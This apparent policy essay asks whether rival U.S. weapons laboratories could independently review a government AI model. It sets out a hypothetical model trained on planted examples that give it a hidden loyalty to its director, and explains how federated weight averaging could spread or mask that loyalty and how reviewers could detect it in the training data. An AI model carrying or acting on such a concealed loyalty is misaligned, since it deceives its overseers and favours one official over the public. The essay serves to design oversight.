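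Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories lead 13 of the mission's applied science projects. The NNSA, which runs the nuclear weapons program, has larger ambitions. In the winter of 2025–26, it asked companies and universities for ideas on developing AI in classified settings, including "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. It has also paid Amazon $10 million from its weapons budget to try out AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop. Neither project is a national model, though a self-improving model could pass a loyalty to its successors.

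The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes a team drawn from all 17 laboratories. The team adapts companies' frontier models for the department and the NNSA, builds specialized scientific models, and creates the benchmarks that test every model's robustness and safety. It is ordinary practice for the same people to build and test a scientific model, since those who build a fusion model, for example, are best able to judge its predictions. If the same team worked on the national model, its members would be evaluating their own work, and staff from all 17 laboratories would have helped build it.

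### Los Alamos and Livermore as rivals

Nuclear weapons design has the same conflict, because laboratories assess warheads they designed. The government has responded by making the laboratories compete. It founded Livermore in 1952 partly to challenge Los Alamos, and the two have competed for designs, money and prestige ever since. An older section of the U.S. Code required the NNSA's stockpile plan to ensure that each laboratory had full access to all weapons data for peer review. A Livermore physicist knows enough to find a mistake in a Los Alamos warhead and would get some professional satisfaction from finding one.

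Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are less separate in their AI work. They have jointly trained a prototype language model, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. They used federated learning, which lets each laboratory keep its sensitive data in-house. Each one trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then averages the three sets of weights, sends the result back to the laboratories, and starts another round.

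Suppose a particular weight is 0.20 in two of the copies and 0.32 in the third:

(0.20 + 0.20 + 0.32) ÷ 3 = 0.24

Averaging has now put a third of the change made at one laboratory into every laboratory's copy, and that laboratory can push the weights in the same direction in the next round. Averaging might remove a planted loyalty or spread it, depending on how strongly the other laboratories' training pulled the weights back. Reviewers could not detect the loyalty by comparing the laboratories' finished models, because the models would be identical.

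The laboratories share weights so that they don't have to share data, but a reviewer would most want the data, because planted examples may be easier to recognize there than in the weights. Livermore's scientists could help build a shared model without ever seeing the text that made it loyal to someone at Los Alamos. The stockpile law, by contrast, gives the rival team all the data.

A rival laboratory can therefore resolve the conflict only if it stays out of the project. Congress could name Livermore as the reviewer, bar it from helping to build the national model, and give it the data and a sealed copy of the model from each stage of training. But reviewing would bring Livermore less money than building could. FedScoop reports that the Senate's draft budget for 2027 recommended about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. A review team of 30 people at $500,000 each would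 cost $15 million a year, about 3% of that. A laboratory head would usually prefer to build, and the best AI researchers might move to a laboratory that was building the model.

Even then, both laboratories would depend on the NNSA. If the NNSA ran the national model, the two rivals would both be working for the model's operator.

### Contracts, money and directors

Laboratory heads are contractors' employees, so the President can't dismiss them as he can dismiss officials, and *Slaughter* doesn't directly apply to them. Congress has also barred anyone, including the President's representatives, from punishing or restraining a weapons laboratory's head for giving the President or Congress a professional opinion on the stockpile. No such protection covers opinions about AI models, though Congress could extend it.

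Laboratory heads have used their independence. In October 1999, President Clinton badly wanted the Senate to approve a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The heads of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they couldn't be certain of maintaining the weapons indefinitely without testing. Their testimony helped the treaty's opponents, and the Senate rejected the treaty a week later. All three kept their posts for at least two more years.

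The executive can still put pressure on the laboratories. The Energy Department approves who heads each laboratory, grades the contractor every year, and ties part of its fee to the grade. It can also change contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, when the department gave the contract to a partnership after a series of management and security scandals. Another partnership took over in 2018. The university was a member of both partnerships and has also long helped to run Livermore, so the two rival laboratories are less separate than they appear.

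A change of contractor takes years, so it couldn't stop a 30-day review. It mainly affects a company that expects to compete for the next contract. Funding changes can take effect faster. Darío Gil, the Genesis Mission's director, is also the under secretary in charge of the department's science programs. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Whether or not those claims are true, an official who ran both a national model and its reviewer's budget could use the budget to weaken the review without openly interfering in it.

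Ordinary scientists have less standing than their directors. In 2014 Los Alamos laid off James Doyle, a political scientist who had published an article arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared the article before publication, but officials later decided that it contained secrets. Los Alamos denied that the layoff was connected to the article. An engineer who reported a disloyal model could expect a similar dispute over what was secret.

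#### The Pentagon's attempt to drop JASON

JASON is a group of several dozen academic scientists whose position as government advisers depends entirely on a contract. Most members hold clearances, and since 1960 they have spent part of each summer answering technical questions. They choose their own new members. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on aging plutonium and agreed that the cores of most warheads would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new plutonium factory.

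JASON has twice lost its main customer. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding it after the group refused to admit members the agency had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the contract. In March 2019 that office declined to renew it and said the change made economic sense. The public learned of the decision in April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing. The NNSA, which wanted JASON's studies for its own work, then arranged a temporary contract, and the group survived.

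JASON kept control of its membership both times, and neither customer could force it to change a finding. But it survived because another agency needed it and was free to pay. A reviewer of the national model would have one subject and probably one customer, and few other agencies would know what it did. In the invented case, a month between contracts would be long enough for the model to enter service without a review. Congress would need to fund the reviewing laboratory directly for several years and forbid deployment while its contract was suspended.

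### What Congress would have to add

The laboratories would need less help with access than the other candidates. They already have suitable staff and machines, and the Energy Department decides on its own contractors' clearances. That control over clearances would be an advantage if the Pentagon ran the model but a weakness if the Energy Department did. An ordinary laboratory clearance wouldn't admit anyone to a special access program, though, and the laboratories' right to all stockpile data doesn't extend to AI training data, so the law would have to provide both kinds of access.

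A laboratory probably couldn't hold a binding veto, because it is a private organization. The Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that Congress couldn't let coal companies set binding rules for their competitors. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy, noting that a federal commission kept final authority. Congress could require applications to a licensing board, whose members are federal officers, to include the laboratory's findings. It could also use a report-and-wait rule, with a 60-day wait that starts when the laboratory reports to Congress. Either rule should require the red team's own report as well as the laboratory head's summary of it.

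Protection from dismissal would then depend mainly on the contractor's willingness to resist. Congress could require the department to give the intelligence committees written reasons for any change to the reviewing laboratory's head, fee or contract during a review. Contractors would still have a reason to please the department, because it awards the next contract.

### Thirty days at Livermore

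Suppose Congress copies the stockpile law almost word for word, with the director of the national model in place of a laboratory head. A red team from Livermore and Sandia arrives on day 1. On day 20 it gives the director eight pages showing that the model treats complaints about him more gently than complaints about anyone else. He reduces this to one sentence in his assessment, which says that the team found minor differences of tone in personnel summaries and suggests further study. His report is due on December 1, long after the model enters service on day 30, and the Secretaries will forward it unchanged.

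Under the adapted law, Livermore has had no part in building the model and has held a sealed copy since the end of pre-training. Its scientists start with the training data, which they have a right to see. On day 9 they find several thousand examples about complaints against senior officials. No single example looks odd, but the ones that name the director nearly always end in his favor. The team spends another week confirming that the finished model also favors the director and the sealed copy doesn't. On day 18 the team's report and the laboratory head's letter go to the President and the intelligence committees, and deployment is then illegal until day 78. The President dismisses the director and orders the program to train the model again without those examples.

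If the examples favored the President, he might hear about them on day 9. He couldn't dismiss Livermore's head himself, but the Energy Secretary could call the company that runs the laboratory and ask for a more cooperative head. The company could refuse, but it would risk losing its next contract. If it agreed, the new head might stop the team's work, but the model would have to stay off until Congress received a report signed by the people who had found the examples.
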